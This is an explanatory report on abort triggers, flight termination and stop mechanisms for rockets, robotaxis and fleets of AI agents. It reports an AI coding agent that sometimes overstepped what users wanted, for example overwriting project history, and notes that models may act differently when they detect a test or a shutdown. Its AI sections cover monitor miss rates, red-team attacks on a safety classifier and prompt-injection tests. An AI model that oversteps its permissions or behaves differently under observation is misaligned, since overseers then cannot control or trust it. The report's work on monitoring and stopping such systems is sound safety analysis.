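In the server example, suppose that halting the fleet by mistake costs $10,000 in delayed work and engineers' time, and that halting it during a real fault prevents $190,000 of damage. The break-even probability of a real fault is 10,000 ÷ 200,000, or 5%, so the company should halt the fleet even if it is 90% sure that nothing is wrong.

L includes only the damage that an abort can still prevent. If half of the damage has already happened, L falls to $95,000 and the break-even probability rises to 9.5%.

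The rule minimises the average cost, so it can't replace a limit on harm. A launch company may not exceed the limits on public risk just because its rocket is expensive, and the server company must still stay within its tolerance of five harmful actions per incident.

### How NASA valued its abort triggers

A rocket may fail too quickly for anyone to estimate p, so engineers decide in advance which measurements will start an abort. The Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket that launched Artemis II, uses abort triggers, each of which combines sensors and software to detect one kind of threat to the crew, such as a loss of control or a dangerous pressure in a booster.

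*Application of Fault Management Theory* (Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson, 2014) explains how NASA chose the abort triggers. NASA valued each trigger by the probability, per flight, that it would save the crew, minus the probability that the crew would die in a false abort. A trigger saves the crew only if the rocket fails, the trigger detects the failure, and the crew escapes in time. A false abort can kill the crew because leaving even a healthy rocket is dangerous: the escape motor might not fire, or the parachutes might not open. It also ends the mission. Lo and colleagues put the price of an SLS flight at perhaps up to a billion dollars and warn that an unnecessary abort could jeopardise the programme.

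NASA's real figures are confidential, so the paper works through a fictitious failure that happens once in 100,000 flights. Two primary triggers can detect its first signs. If they miss it, a secondary trigger can detect its later effects, when the crew has less time to get away. In a billion flights, the failure would happen 10,000 times:

| Trigger | Failures it could detect | Failures it detects | Crews saved |
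|---|---|---|---|
| First primary | 8,000 | 7,600 | 6,840 |
| Second primary | 2,000 | 1,900 | 760 |
| Secondary | 500 | 495 | 50 |
| **Total** | | **9,995** | **7,650** |

Of the other 2,350 crews, only five die because no trigger detects the failure, and the rest die because they cannot get away in time. If the primary triggers never missed anything, 350 more crews would survive, but 2,000 would still die. To save those 2,000, NASA would need earlier warning or a better escape system.

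The example leaves out false aborts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of aborts from a healthy rocket kill the crew. The results for a billion flights depend heavily on how often the triggers are wrong:

| Chance of a false abort per flight | Healthy missions lost | Crews lost in false aborts | Net crews saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 7,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,650 |

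At a false abort rate of 1 in 10,000 flights, NASA would lose about 38 healthy missions for each crew it saved from this failure. If false aborts happened more often than about once in 6,500 flights, they would kill more crews than the triggers saved.

NASA gave the full credit for a rescue to whichever trigger would fire first. This can make a trigger look valuable even if another one would have caught the same failure a moment later. Lo and colleagues describe a more accurate method, which is to add triggers one at a time, starting with the most useful, and to stop when the number of crews the next one would save is barely higher than the number of missions it would lose to false aborts. NASA did not use this method for the SLS because it was complex and the schedule was tight. The simpler calculation already had large uncertainties and relied on a good deal of engineering judgement.

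### Late aborts

When a rocket loses control, it usually turns faster and faster, so a trigger with a high limit will still detect the problem, but later. Hanson, Hill and Beard, in *Launch Vehicle Abort Analysis for Failures Leading to Loss of Control*, conclude that for this kind of failure the main tradeoff is between false aborts and late ones, rather than missed ones.

The engineers who set abort limits on rotation rates for Ares I, a crewed rocket that NASA cancelled in 2010, first assumed that the rates in normal flights followed a bell curve. They set the limits so that a false abort should happen once in a million flights. But they got false aborts when they simulated just 2,000 normal flights, because extreme readings were much more common than the bell curve predicted. They then fitted a separate curve to the highest 5% of readings and added margins for strong gusts and for anything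 the simulations had missed.

They also had to allow for the length of the flight. If a climb has 100 independent sections, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false abort, the total chance is about 1 in 10,000. To keep the total at one in a million, each section's chance must be no more than 1 in 100 million. A monitor that checks 100,000 AI actions an hour has the same problem, because even a tiny error rate per action can produce false alarms all day.

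### Persistence and voting

One way to prevent false aborts is persistence, which requires a reading to stay beyond its limit for a set time before it counts. Suppose random noise pushes 1 reading in 1,000 over the limit. If the readings are independent, the chance that three given readings in a row are all over it is one in a billion. Waiting for three readings delays a real abort by two readings. Persistence does not help with a broken sensor that keeps giving the same wrong value.

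Smoothing the data also delays detection. On Ares I, smoothed readings had lower peaks, so the engineers could set tighter limits without causing more false aborts. But Hanson and colleagues found that raw readings with higher limits saved more crews because they showed the problem sooner.

Voting protects against broken sensors by comparing several of them. Fussell and Rahaman (2018), in *Knowing When to Stop*, calculated the chances of error for several arrangements, using notional but realistic failure rates:

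| Arrangement | Missed abort | False abort | Either error, including software faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| Two sensors, either of which can trigger an abort | 1 in 1,700,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 210,000 |
| Four sensors, three of which must agree | 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 5,600,000 | 1 in 310,000 |
| Two sensors plus one that measures something else, any of which can trigger an abort | Less than 1 in a billion | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 190,000 |

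Adding a second sensor makes missed aborts much rarer but doubles the false ones, since either sensor can now cause one. Requiring three sensors out of four to agree reduces both kinds of error, but it needs more complicated software, which in this example adds more risk than the four sensors do.

If the two sensors failed independently, both would miss an emergency about once in 14 billion flights. Fussell and Rahaman's figure is 1 in 1.7 million because sensors can fail together, for instance if they come from the same faulty batch. Two sensors that measure different things, such as pressure and temperature, are less likely to fail for the same reason.

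### Failures with a shared cause

*Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology* (Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, 2015) analyses a complete trigger of the kind used on a crewed rocket, using a mix of published and fictitious data. Four sensors measure the pressure in a fuel tank and send their readings through two electronics boxes to three flight computers. Each computer averages the four readings and recommends an abort if the average stays below 25 pounds per square inch for a set time.

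The computers average the readings of four sensors, and the normal pressure is 40. If one sensor breaks and reads zero, the average falls to 30 and the flight continues. If two read zero, the average falls to 20 and the crew aborts for no reason. The design is weaker against missed aborts, because a single broken sensor can cause one. If the pressure really drops to 20 while one sensor is stuck at its maximum of 60, the average is 30 and the computers don't detect the emergency.

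Melcher and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the chances of a false abort and a missed abort during a ten-minute flight. The bound for a false abort was 5.66 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1.8 million. If a real emergency occurs, the bound for a missed abort was 3.73 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 2.7 million. When they did not know how a part would fail, they assumed the worst case for each calculation.

The largest contributions to both figures all came from shared causes, such as a design flaw, an assembly mistake or strong vibration, that disable several parts at once. Shared-cause failures of flight computer hardware made up about three-quarters of the bound for false aborts. At the paper's failure rates, two of the three computers would fail independently in only about 1 flight in 2 billion. Shared causes raise that rate to about 1 in 2.3 million, nearly 900 times as high.

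The engineers also tested screening, in which software rejects readings that look corrupt before the computers average them. Screening reduced the bound for false aborts by 10.7% and the bound for missed aborts by 10.3%. The gain was small because screening cannot repair a failed computer. The screening software can also fail, which cancelled roughly a quarter to a third of its benefit.

The bound for missed aborts seems too low for the version without screening, because it leaves out the case where a single sensor sticks. By the paper's rates, the chance that one of the four sensors sticks at its maximum could be as high as 1 in 47,000 per flight. Screening would catch that failure easily, so it is probably worth much more than 10%.

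### The faulty sensors on STS-51-F

Faulty sensors caused a working engine to shut down on the Space Shuttle Challenger during mission STS-51-F on July 29, 1985. Each main engine had two sensors that measured the temperature of a fuel pump. According to NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report*, both readings for engine 1 were above the limit 5 minutes 43 seconds after liftoff, and the engine shut down.

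The computer that controlled each engine could reject a reading too extreme to be real. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) explains that the computer identified one of engine 1's sensors as faulty. But the other sensor drifted into a range too hot for a healthy pump yet low enough to be believable. The pump was probably fine, since its pressure was normal and a valve that would have opened wider for an overheating pump had not moved. Requiring the high reading to persist before shutdown would not have saved the engine, because the sensor kept reading high, but checking the reading against the valve might have.

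Challenger had enough speed to continue to a lower orbit than planned. Then, 8 minutes 13 seconds after liftoff, one of the two sensors on engine 3 also began to read high. If the other sensor had read high too, the computer would have shut down a second engine. Jenny Howard, the flight controller responsible for the engines, called "limits to inhibit", and Mission Control told the crew to switch off the automatic shutdown.

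This was risky, because an overheating pump could make the engine explode. But both sides of the break-even rule had changed since liftoff. Half of the six temperature sensors had now failed, and sensors of this type had failed on earlier flights too, so another high reading was weaker evidence of a real fault. A false shutdown had also become far more dangerous, because Challenger needed two engines to reach orbit and could not then safely divert to a landing site across the Atlantic. If a false shutdown would have been about as bad as an engine failure, C was roughly equal to L and the break-even probability was about 50%.

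Nobody knows whether the last sensor would have failed. Howard's decision was reasonable either way, and Mission Control could act on it within seconds because the teams regularly practised handling such failures and had rehearsed a very similar ascent three days before the launch.

### Why the balance differs between rockets

A stop before liftoff mostly just delays the mission. On July 12, a faulty coolant valve caused all three of Challenger's engines to shut down three seconds before liftoff, and NASA launched it 17 days later. The first such cutoff, on Discovery in June 1984, delayed the launch by two months, and NASA had to rearrange the mission's payloads. These delays are expensive, but much less so than abandoning a mission in flight. C is therefore smaller on the pad, so it makes sense to stop there on weaker evidence.

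Better measurements can reduce false stops without adding danger. Field measurements, for example, allowed experts to loosen the over-cautious lightning rules.

For flight termination, the balance depends on whether anyone is on board. Destroying a healthy uncrewed rocket wastes the vehicle and its cargo, while failing to destroy a dangerous one can kill people on the ground. Engineers therefore bias the automatic systems on uncrewed rockets towards destruction. According to NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024), many unrecoverable errors in such a system will lead it to destroy the rocket.

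With astronauts on board, the same error could kill them before they could escape. According to an earlier NASA bulletin, from March 2023, the agency's standards for crewed rockets require a termination system to withstand two faults without firing by mistake. Companies now want to reuse systems developed for uncrewed rockets, and these systems lack some of that protection.

Adding a second unit makes it more likely that at least one will fire when it should, but also more likely that one will fire by mistake. Engineers therefore have to build protection against accidental firing into each unit, for instance with several electronic switches that must all close before the charges can fire. Crewed rockets still have to meet the range's requirements for protecting the public, so their designers can't just make the system harder to fire. They have to reduce both accidental firings and failures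 to fire, which takes more hardware and more testing.

### Error rates of an AI monitor

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor with published rates for both errors. Claude Code used to ask users to approve most commands. In "auto mode", a classifier makes these decisions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes two stages. A fast filter checks each action and errs toward blocking. A slower check, which reasons step by step, then reconsiders only the actions the filter blocked.

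Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions. To measure misses, it used 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

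The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. The 17% is also uncertain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

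Anthropic can tolerate false alarms because each one costs little. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. If a retry costs 10 cents and a harmful action costs $1,000, blocking is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.01%. Stopping the whole session at every alarm would raise the cost of each false alarm and make even a 0.4% false-alarm rate hard to tolerate on long tasks.

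Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, and it ends the run if no user is present. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate of 0.4%, the chance that three given harmless actions would all be blocked is about 1 in 16 million, so three blocks in a row are very unlikely to be due to chance. The blocked actions may still be harmless, though, if the task requires a step that the classifier always misjudges.

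Miss rates also depend on the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary of a stress test with 128 scenarios, reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Operators should therefore measure a classifier on their own agents' work before relying on either report's figures.

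Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer on and 19.03% of the time with full access. But attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so most of their resistance came from the models themselves. A low attack success rate is weak evidence of a good monitor if the agent rarely does anything the monitor needs to catch.

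### People who approve everything

When nearly every request is harmless, human reviewers miss more of the harmful ones than these classifiers do. This is called alarm fatigue, and it explains why Anthropic replaced the approval requests, 97% of which its users were approving.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for an experiment. While each tester worked on a coding task, Anthropic changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

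People probably do better on their own projects than the comparison suggests, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product. But these caveats explain the decline during a session less well, and such a decline is what we would expect if people stop reading.

People do pay attention to other kinds of request. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands, and they involve decisions that users have opinions about. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, which is sensible as long as there are few enough changes for them to read each one.

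The same problem could affect the server company's approvals for dangerous steps. If its staff approve hundreds a day, the company should test those staff the same way it tests its comparison program, by occasionally inserting a harmful request that cannot run.

### Halting on two alarms or three

The example so far assumes that the company's comparison program finds every harmful action and never raises a false alarm. Suppose instead, for illustration, that it detects 90% of harmful actions and raises one false alarm per 100,000 actions. This false alarm rate is far lower than auto mode's 0.4%, which would mean 400 false alarms an hour in this fleet, because it is easier to notice that a database has disappeared than to judge whether a user agreed to delete it.

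At 100,000 actions an hour, a healthy fleet produces one false alarm an hour, or 24 a day. An engineer who receives that many is likely to stop taking them seriously, so the company wants the fleet to halt automatically when alarms come close together. The fault in the example makes 1 action in 10,000 harmful, which adds nine real alarms an hour and brings the total to ten.

The company counts the alarms in separate ten-minute windows and halts the fleet at the end of any window that contains enough of them. The average number per window is 0.17 when the fleet is healthy and 1.67 during the fault. If alarms are independent, the chance of exactly k alarms in a window with an average of m is:

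e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!

For a healthy fleet, this gives a 0.07% chance of three or more alarms. With 144 windows a day, that is one false halt in about ten days. During the fault, the chance is 23% per window, so the company needs an average of 4.3 windows, or 43 minutes, to catch it. The other rows follow in the same way, and the harmful actions include those during the minute that a halt takes:

| Alarms needed for a halt | False halts | Average time to catch the fault | Faults still uncaught after 20 minutes | Harmful actions, on average |
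|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22 a day | 12 minutes | 4% | 2.2 |
| Two | 1.8 a day | 20 minutes | 25% | 3.5 |
| Three | 1 in 10 days | 43 minutes | 59% | 7.3 |

The company has 30 minutes to stop the fleet. The third window ends at 30 minutes, which leaves no time for the halt, so the company has to catch the fault in the first two windows. A threshold of three alarms usually fails to catch it by then. A threshold of two catches it three times out of four, but also stops a healthy fleet almost twice a day.

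Whether those false halts are worth it depends on how often real faults occur. If there is one every 100 days, only about 0.6% of halts under the two-alarm rule are justified, well below the break-even probability of 5%. Under the three-alarm rule, about 9% are justified, which is above break-even. But that rule lets an average of seven harmful actions through, and the company tolerates at most five.

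Neither rule is good enough with this monitor, so the company has to improve it. It could add a second check of each alarm, as auto mode does. If this check removed 90% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, halting on two alarms would cause one false halt about every 51 days, and about a third of all halts would be justified. The fleet would take an average of 4.1 harmful actions before it stopped, which is within the tolerance. But a third of faults would still be uncaught after 20 minutes, because the second check also discards some real alarms. To do better, the company would have to detect more of the harmful actions or run fewer copies.

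### When alarms are not independent

These figures all assume that one alarm does not make another more likely. But an update to a popular program could make many healthy servers look damaged at once. If false alarms still averaged one an hour but arrived in groups of three, the three-alarm rule would halt the fleet almost eight times a day instead of once in ten days.

If the company counted alarms with the same apparent cause as a single alarm, it could miss the kind of fault that a fleet halt is for, because a flaw in the model is also a shared cause. It would be safer to check a different measurement, as engineers did with the pump valve after STS-51-F. For example, if the servers look damaged but customers' websites are all working normally, a false alarm is more likely.

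Missed alarms can share a cause too. A detection rate of 90% might mean that the program has a 90% chance of detecting any harmful action, or that it always detects nine kinds and never detects the tenth. Copying private records, for example, leaves a server unchanged, so a before-and-after comparison will find nothing. If a fault made the agents copy records, the company could wait for any number of windows without getting a real alarm. To catch the copying, the company would have to measure something else, such as how much data leaves each server.

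## Choosing the stopping action and proving that it works

Under US launch rules, ending a flight must not put the public at more risk than letting it continue. eCFR's *Safety criteria* applies this requirement to where engineers may place flight safety limits, so they have to compare the two risks before launch. The FAA describes the requirement as common sense, but it is easy to forget during an emergency. An alarm shows that something is wrong, but not whether a stop will help, which depends on where the rocket is and what the stop does to it.

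### When ending a flight adds risk

Some useful flight paths from Florida pass over Bermuda. If a rocket drifts off the last of these paths while debris from a breakup would still land on the island, destroying it immediately would endanger people, but destroying it a little later would drop the debris into the sea. The FAA's solution is to move the limits that trigger destruction further from the normal path, which exposes nobody else because there is only ocean there. Engineers then draw the debris footprint for each simulated abort and check that none touches the island.

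In an invented example, destroying the rocket now would cause 0.02 casualties on average. If the range waits 20 seconds, the debris will miss the island. During the wait, there is a 10% chance that the rocket breaks up by itself, with the same consequences as an abort. There is also a 2% chance that it hits the island whole and explodes, which would cause 0.3 casualties on average:

casualties from waiting = 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.008

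Waiting is less than half as dangerous as destroying the rocket immediately. But if the rocket had more than a 6% chance of hitting the island in one piece, destroying it immediately would be safer.

The best moment to stop a flight also depends on the kind of stop. An operator can destroy the vehicle, cut its thrust, send it to an emergency landing site or combine these, and FAA workshop slides note that the choice may change during a flight. A landing keeps the vehicle under control, so the operator can steer it away from people, but something else may fail on the way down. An explosion high in the atmosphere scatters debris over a wide area, so it is usually better to let a rocket that has lost thrust fall to a low altitude before destroying it. Venting the fuel scatters very little debris, so an operator who can do that should do it at once.

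Operators normally switch flight termination off after the last health check before orbit, partly because an accidental firing could leave debris in orbit. They can do this only if the rest of the flight includes no events that are unusually likely to cause a failure, and an abort would no longer materially reduce the risk of a disaster.

The FAA doesn't count a reduction in conditional expected casualties as material if it is by a factor of less than two, because nobody knows precisely where people will be or how a rocket will break up. Nor does it count any reduction once the figure is below 0.001. For example, if a failure would cause 0.004 casualties on average without an abort, the operator may switch the abort system off if an abort would only reduce that to 0.003, but has to leave it on if an abort would reduce it to 0.001.

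### Driverless cars that stopped

Robotaxis show that standing still can be dangerous too. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark, and a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street and blocked traffic. Waymo said afterwards that it had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had driven through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from Waymo's staff first. So many requests came in at once that the answers were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

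Requesting human help is sensible when a single car can't determine how to proceed. It became a problem because one power cut left many cars needing help from the same small group of people at once. A company whose AI agents wait for human approval could have the same problem after a faulty software update. Waymo eventually suspended its service and instructed the cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in groups. Parking at the roadside takes longer than stopping in the lane, but it leaves the road open for other traffic, including ambulances.

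In 2026 Waymo used a narrower stop, pausing driverless freeway rides nationwide but keeping its cars running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). California had already barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

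The same article reports Waymo's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Stopping the city service too would have sent many passengers back to human drivers and, if that figure is right, caused more injuries. The average is little evidence about safety in freeway construction zones, though, so it doesn't count against the freeway pause. A car already on a freeway can't safely stop in its lane, so it makes sense to apply such a pause before a trip begins.

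### From blocking one action to withdrawing a model

An AI operator also has several ways to stop a system. For agents that maintain servers, they run roughly from mild to severe:

| Action | What it can leave half done | Whom it cuts off |
|---|---|---|
| **Block one action** | A task with one step missing | The customer waiting for that task |
| **Remove write access**, so that agents can read but not change anything | Every change in progress | Customers who need changes, though they still get reports |
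| **Pause one copy** | Its current task, perhaps on a server it had taken offline | The customer it is working for |
| **Fleet halt** | Tasks on up to 2,000 servers | Every customer, including any who need an urgent repair |
| **Return to an older model** | Work that the older model can't continue | People who rely on the newer model's abilities |
| **Withdrawal** | Anything that customers have built around the model | All users, until the model returns or they find another |

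The order reflects how many people each action affects, but a mild action can still do serious damage at the wrong moment. Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's database to a new disk. It switches the shop off, copies the database, switches the shop on again and deletes the old copy. If a monitor blocks the deletion, the shop just has a spare copy, but if it blocks switching the shop back on, the shop stays closed. The operator therefore needs to know which steps are safe places to stop, or arrange the work so that more of them are.

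An operator can return to an older model only if it has kept that version and the instructions and permissions that worked with it. The older model may also lack a fix for a fault discovered later. Withdrawing a model affects people who have no part in the problem, as when the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026.

The server company can estimate the harm from stopping and from continuing, as launch engineers do. Suppose that 100 of its 2,000 copies are in the middle of an update at any moment, and that 2% of servers abandoned halfway fail to restart. An immediate halt would take about two customers' services offline, which the company counts as harm. If the copies are allowed to finish, they would take an average of five more actions each, or 500 in all. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, those 500 would include 0.05 harmful actions on average.

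Letting the copies finish is therefore much safer, unless more than 1 action in 250 is harmful. A fault that bad would cause about 33 harmful actions in five minutes. The program that compares each server with its earlier state would then raise about 30 alarms at once, so the company can recognize the fault. The company lets copies finish their updates by default, and stops them in the middle if a single comparison raises 30 alarms.

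### How engineers show that a stop will work

For the most dangerous launches, the 0.999 reliability standard applies separately to the onboard and ground parts of the termination system, so a stop that depends on both may still fail about once in 500 attempts.

Nobody could prove such reliability by destroying rockets. If a system works in every one of n independent trials, the number of trials needed to support a reliability of R with 95% confidence is:

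n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln R

Demonstrating a reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence through trials alone would take 2,995 trials without a failure. Engineers instead estimate the design's reliability from the ways its parts can fail, and they test the parts in harsher conditions than those expected in flight.

A less dangerous launch can use a less reliable system. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft published for comment, proposes a reliability of 0.900 at 95% confidence for these systems, which would take only 29 trials to demonstrate. The figure covers false aborts as well as missed ones, because the draft counts destroying a healthy rocket as a system failure. If the system could not survive the conditions in which someone might need it, the operator has to treat its reliability as zero.

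Under the draft, every component goes through at least eight thermal cycles between −24°C and 61°C, or a wider range if the flight requires it. Sample units that will never fly go through at least 16 cycles, with limits 10 degrees more extreme. Engineers also shake these samples for at least twice as long as they shake the units that will fly.

Duplicate units can make a system much more reliable than its parts. If two units each work 97% of the time and fail independently, both fail about once in 1,100 attempts. But if a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a fire between them, the pair fails about once in 270 attempts. The draft therefore recommends separating the units physically. If the termination system shares hardware with the rest of the rocket, engineers also have to check that no single fault or pair of faults could disable both the rocket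 and the means of destroying it.

US test ranges share a more detailed standard. The FAA accepted its 2019 edition as a way to show high reliability, and the ranges have since updated it. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) covers several analyses that look for hidden weaknesses:

- single-point failures, in which one broken part disables the system
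- bent pins, which can connect the wrong wires inside a plug
- sneak circuits, which are unintended electrical paths
- fratricide, in which destroying one stage cuts the termination system's connection to another before it can act

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already required operators to account for single-point failures and sneak circuits when they calculated reliability. Fratricide has a close equivalent in a fleet of AI agents. If the company first shuts down a machine that relays the stop command, copies further along the network will never receive it.

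Software needs independent checks because its author may misunderstand the requirement and then write a test with the same misunderstanding. For safety-critical software, the eCFR requires tests by a team independent of the developers, and nobody may approve their own work. Independence is harder to achieve when AI writes the code, because if one model writes both the stop software and its tests, the same mistake could affect both.

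Finally, engineers test the whole chain at once. The FAA's draft requires this end-to-end test to use the final flight configuration and to happen no earlier than 14 days before the first planned launch date. The operator has to repeat it if anything might have damaged the system since, including a lightning strike or someone unplugging and reconnecting a cable, because a badly reconnected plug can disable a system that has passed every test.

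### Starship's late breakup

On Starship's first full test flight, in April 2023, the termination system received its command and fired, but the rocket kept tumbling in one piece. *Termination shock* (O'Callaghan, 2023) places the system's activation at 3 minutes 12 seconds after liftoff and the explosion at 3 minutes 59 seconds. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, put the delay at about 40 seconds.

The charges should have torn the tanks open and ignited the propellant almost instantly. Musk said that rupturing the tanks took "way too long" and that denser air lower down had probably helped to destroy the vehicle. The debris fell harmlessly into the Gulf of Mexico. If the rocket had veered off course just after launch, with thousands of spectators nearby, a 40-second delay could have been disastrous.

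SpaceX had replaced the human decision with an automatic one, which is normally a big improvement. A NASA manager told O'Callaghan that a person may take three to five seconds to decide, while an automatic system takes milliseconds. Starship's system saved those few seconds, but the charges did not break the rocket apart, which caused a delay of about 40 seconds. Latency measured only up to the detonators would have looked excellent because it left out that delay. The FAA measures until, for example, the rocket's predicted impact point stops moving or its net thrust reaches zero.

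Musk thought the rocket needed a much longer detonating cord. The FAA required 63 corrective actions before another launch, partly because the termination system had been ineffective. By mid-September, SpaceX was installing a new system on the next Starship. SpaceX said that when that rocket's upper stage failed in November 2023, the system activated and the stage broke up.

AI operators can make a similar mistake by confirming only that each agent has received a stop command. An agent may already have sent a server a command to delete a million files, and the server can keep deleting them after the agent has stopped. A test therefore has to check the server as well as the agent.

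### Public figures on stopping AI models

OpenAI's two public figures differ widely. The company says it can stop a model's output during research work in 35 seconds, but it took about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o in a real incident with a model that hundreds of millions of people used.

Neither figure shows how often a stop would fail, or whether it would also end commands that an agent had already started. To show this, a developer would have to run repeated drills and publish the number of attempts, the failures and the slowest stopping time. An average time would be less useful than the slowest, because the copy that takes an hour to stop may be the one doing the damage.

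Models may also act differently when they detect a test or a shutdown, so operators should build stops that work without the model's cooperation, such as external software that blocks its commands.

### A write pause at two alarms

The server company chooses two actions for its fleet, a write pause and a halt. If its monitor confirms two alarms in the same ten-minute window, software automatically starts the write pause, which removes write access from every copy. The copies can still read and report, and they have up to 12 minutes to finish an update they have already begun. At three alarms, the on-call engineer decides whether to halt the fleet.

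The write pause can be automatic because a false pause costs less than a false fleet halt. Suppose a false pause costs $1,000 and a false halt costs $10,000, and either action would prevent $190,000 of damage in a real fault. The break-even probability of a real fault is then about 0.5% for the pause, compared with 5% for the halt, so the company can pause writes on much weaker evidence. With the improved monitor, two false alarms would coincide only about once every 51 days.

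After the pause, the engineer has time to investigate a third alarm. The comparison program runs every five minutes, so the alarm may concern damage from before the pause. If the damage happened after the pause, and no copy was finishing an update on that server, then probably either the pause failed on at least one copy or the harm does not require write access, as when an agent copies private records. Either would justify a fleet halt.

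When three or more alarms arrive in the same window, the write pause still starts automatically, and the engineer decides about the halt while the pause is in force. The pause does not end on its own, so the agents cannot start new changes even if the engineer is slow to answer.

### Testing the stop on live copies

The company can test its stop far more often than a launch company can, because the stop pauses an agent rather than destroying a rocket. It picks copies at random, removes their write access, and has a test program attempt a harmless change with each copy's permissions. The server must refuse the change within one minute. If the company tests every copy twice, it gets 4,000 results, and it needs only 2,995 without a failure to match the 0.999 standard.

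But these trials are not independent, because every copy relies on the same stop software. Stopping copies one at a time would not reveal a mistake in the program that sends the command to the whole fleet, so the company also runs a one-minute write pause across the fleet every week, and after any change to the model, its permissions or the stop software. After 29 weeks without a failure, these drills support a reliability of 0.900. Demonstrating 0.999 this way would take more than 57 years.

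A second way to stop the fleet would help more than decades of drills. The company already has one, because the copies lose their access unless the company renews it. If the stop command and the expiring access each worked 97% of the time, and never failed for the same reason, the two together would work about 99.9% of the time. To support the 97% figure, the company needs 99 drills of each method without a failure, which takes just under two years if it tests both every week. The company has to switch off the stop command when it tests the expiring access, or it won't know which of the two worked.

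### Conditions for starting again

After a stop, customers will want their service back and staff will want to fix things quickly, so the company writes its restart conditions in advance. It can start from the launch rules in the eCFR, which require operators to be able to return a rocket to a safe state after an aborted countdown and, before the next flight, to deal with any anomaly that affects public safety.

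The FAA draft is stricter about the termination system itself. If a test of the system fails, the operator must leave everything as it was until it has contacted an FAA representative, unless people are in danger. The operator must then find the root cause, check that similar parts do not have the same problem, and get its findings approved before the flight.

The company's agents may start making changes again only when all of these are true:

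1. Staff saved the logs, settings and model version before anyone changed them.
2. Every interrupted update is complete or undone, and the affected servers are working.
3. Engineers know what caused the alarms and have checked the other servers for the same damage.
4. The stop took effect on every copy within one minute. If it did not, the company has repaired it and repeated the fleet-wide drill.
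5. If the fix changed the model, its instructions or its permissions, the agents have repeated the rehearsal of 10 million actions without causing harm.
6. Someone who did not work on the fix has approved it.

After a false alarm with an obvious cause, such as a planned change that the monitor flagged as damage, the company might meet these conditions within an hour. As long as the engineers cannot find the cause of an alarm, the agents may read and report but not make changes. This rule will sometimes restrict a healthy fleet, but an unexplained alarm may come from a fault that is still there.

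After a real fault, the company restarts in stages, with 20 copies on the first day, 200 on the second and all 2,000 on the third. Twenty copies take 24,000 actions a day. If the fix has failed and 1 action in 10,000 is still harmful, they will take 2.4 harmful actions on average that day. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful actions has about an 88% chance of catching at least one of them. At this rate, 20 copies would take 50 hours to cause five harmful actions, while the full fleet would take 30 minutes.

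A fix that requires a new rehearsal keeps most of the fleet idle for about six days, four for the rehearsal and two for the first stages. The company can't leave its customers' servers unpatched for that long, because attackers may exploit a security flaw. So it needs either enough engineers to install the urgent updates by hand or an older version of the agent that has passed its own rehearsal and doesn't have the fault.

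## Deciding who has the authority to stop

Keeping most of a fleet idle for six days costs money and annoys customers, so managers responsible for a company's revenue may stop the fleet too late or restart it too soon. Launch companies face the same temptation, but in the US an officer from outside the company has traditionally held the power to destroy their rockets.

### The range safety officer

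In its safety rules for the US Space Force's Eastern Range in Florida and Western Range in California, Space Systems Command (2022) calls the person who can end a flight the mission flight control officer. NASA usually calls this person the range safety officer. A rocket that depends on a destruct command from the ground may not launch without this officer on duty.

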